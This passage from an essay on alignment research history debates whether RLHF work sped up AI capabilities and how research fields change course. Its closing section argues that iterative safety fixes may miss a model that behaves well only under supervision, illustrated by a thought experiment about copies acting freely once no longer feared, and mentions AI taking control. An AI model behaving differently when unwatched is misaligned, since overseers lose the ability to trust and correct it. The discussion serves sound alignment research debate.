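Ngo's history shows that alignment researchers helped to build commercial chatbots. Whether they were wrong to do so is harder to establish.

Christiano (2023) still defends his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He thinks people learn more about these failures by building and studying a system than by arguing about it in advance. He also says that progress on RLHF is not always progress on alignment, so each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

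Christiano doubts that RLHF research sped up AI much. He thinks companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers, and guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he adds that Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

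One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano answered that people would have noticed how good language models had become even without ChatGPT, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also pointed out that many other causes mattered, including transformers and decisions at Google and Microsoft. If each cause got as much credit as RLHF did, the total would be far larger than the change they are supposed to explain.

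Ngo replies that in the InstructGPT research, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. The researcher Beth Barnes cautions that the small model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters. The comparison is still good evidence that RLHF improved the product, but it can't show how long other people would have taken to make the same improvement.

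A weaker part of Christiano's defence is his argument that avoiding RLHF would only have delayed progress and made it more abrupt later, once people realised what the models could do. Marks agrees with most of Christiano's reasons but thinks arguments of this kind look bad or half-baked in retrospect. If AI can soon speed up its own development through better software, early progress may just make later progress come sooner.

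Marks would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and says the key question is whether they made things worse. On the positive side, current models mostly refrain from causing serious harm and do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. Marks also defends trying simple methods first, because if debate seemed to work, researchers who had never tried RLHF couldn't tell whether the debate itself had helped or the human judgements alone were responsible. Ngo answers that much of what went well was luck, but concedes that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

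The answer also depends on which alternative people have in mind. Alignment would probably be less advanced relative to capabilities than it is now if the alignment community had never existed, but it might be more advanced if the same people had refused to work on capabilities. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging a framing because it keeps the people the same and changes what they worked on, but we have less historical evidence for it.

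Another commenter on Ngo's series suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially when models were weak, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, a better framing might not have changed the outcome much.

A review in 2017 might not have rejected RLHF either. One commenter pointed out that even Yudkowsky had praised a later OpenAI paper on summarising text with RLHF. He praised it because the researchers foresaw that the method would break down if they relied on it too heavily, and measured how heavily they could rely on it before it did. Ngo said this made the work look a bit more like a reasonable bet that turned out badly than a predictable mistake.

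By 2022, though, reviewers could have checked whether anyone was working seriously on the step after RLHF without forecasting anything. Ngo similarly proposes that people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on and say when those beliefs change. The RLHF case supports short, repeated checks like these more than it supports a long search for the right framing at the start.

### Changes of course that people could afford

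Research groups sometimes change direction quickly. In 2018 and 2019, the few people at DeepMind who were thinking seriously about AGI expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. One team worked on a game world called Gaia, where agents would develop intelligence through activities like hunting and eating each other. DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains much of what people know about the world. In 2020, he and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model.

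DeepMind could switch because a competitor had already shown that the alternative worked, and because its researchers could reuse some of their methods. They had used human feedback to train virtual characters to follow instructions, and could now use it to train chatbots. The new direction was also potentially very profitable. But a direction that is easy to switch to isn't necessarily better for the world, and Ngo regards speeding up language models as a very direct advance in AI capabilities.

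Alignment researchers have also changed their minds about a central problem. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether people could ever get an AI to understand human values. The leading systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments, which contained little information about human values. According to Transformer, language models then absorbed many of these values from human writing, and developers could begin to guide them with written principles. This correction took little effort because technology developed by others had made much of the old task unnecessary. Developers still have to get an AI to care about those values.

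The switch to neural networks came after a much longer delay, but it was quick. Video game sales had already funded the development of graphics chips, and researchers could compare designs on ImageNet, a shared test of image recognition. On a smaller scale, comparison also helped DeepMind's interpretability team change direction when it turned away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing results on specific tasks.

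In all of these cases, people could see that another approach worked better, or that the old one was falling short, before they committed to a new one. This seems to have mattered more than how carefully they first stated the problem. They could also reuse some of their skills or equipment, and they didn't have to wait for a disaster to find out which approach was better.

Some people expect the same of the full alignment problem. Leike says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take control. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes and fix one cause after another.

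Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* answers with a thought experiment. Slow-witted demons capture Decker and make him do their office work. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. Then they decide to make a million superhumanly strong copies of him. The demons have fixed every fault they have seen, but they still know little about what Decker will do once he no longer has to fear them.

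The aviation comparison works for faults that remain visible and don't depend on who is in charge. Metal fatigue, for example, develops the same way whether or not inspectors have the power to ground the plane. Many faults in current models are similar, since developers can find them, retrain the model and test it again. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If the field wrongly assumes that a model's behaviour under supervision predicts its behaviour without supervision, developers might correct faults successfully for years and never discover that mistake.

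A wrong framing would do the most damage here, where a review also has the least evidence to work with. Researchers can still shorten some late corrections without knowing which framing is wrong. In the invented example, suppose a second, smaller group works from a different framing. If the first team's framing fails, that team can take over the second group's tools and trained people, and so lose 12 months instead of 24. This saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months on average, as much as the better review. But it works only if people survive the failure and still have control of their AI systems.
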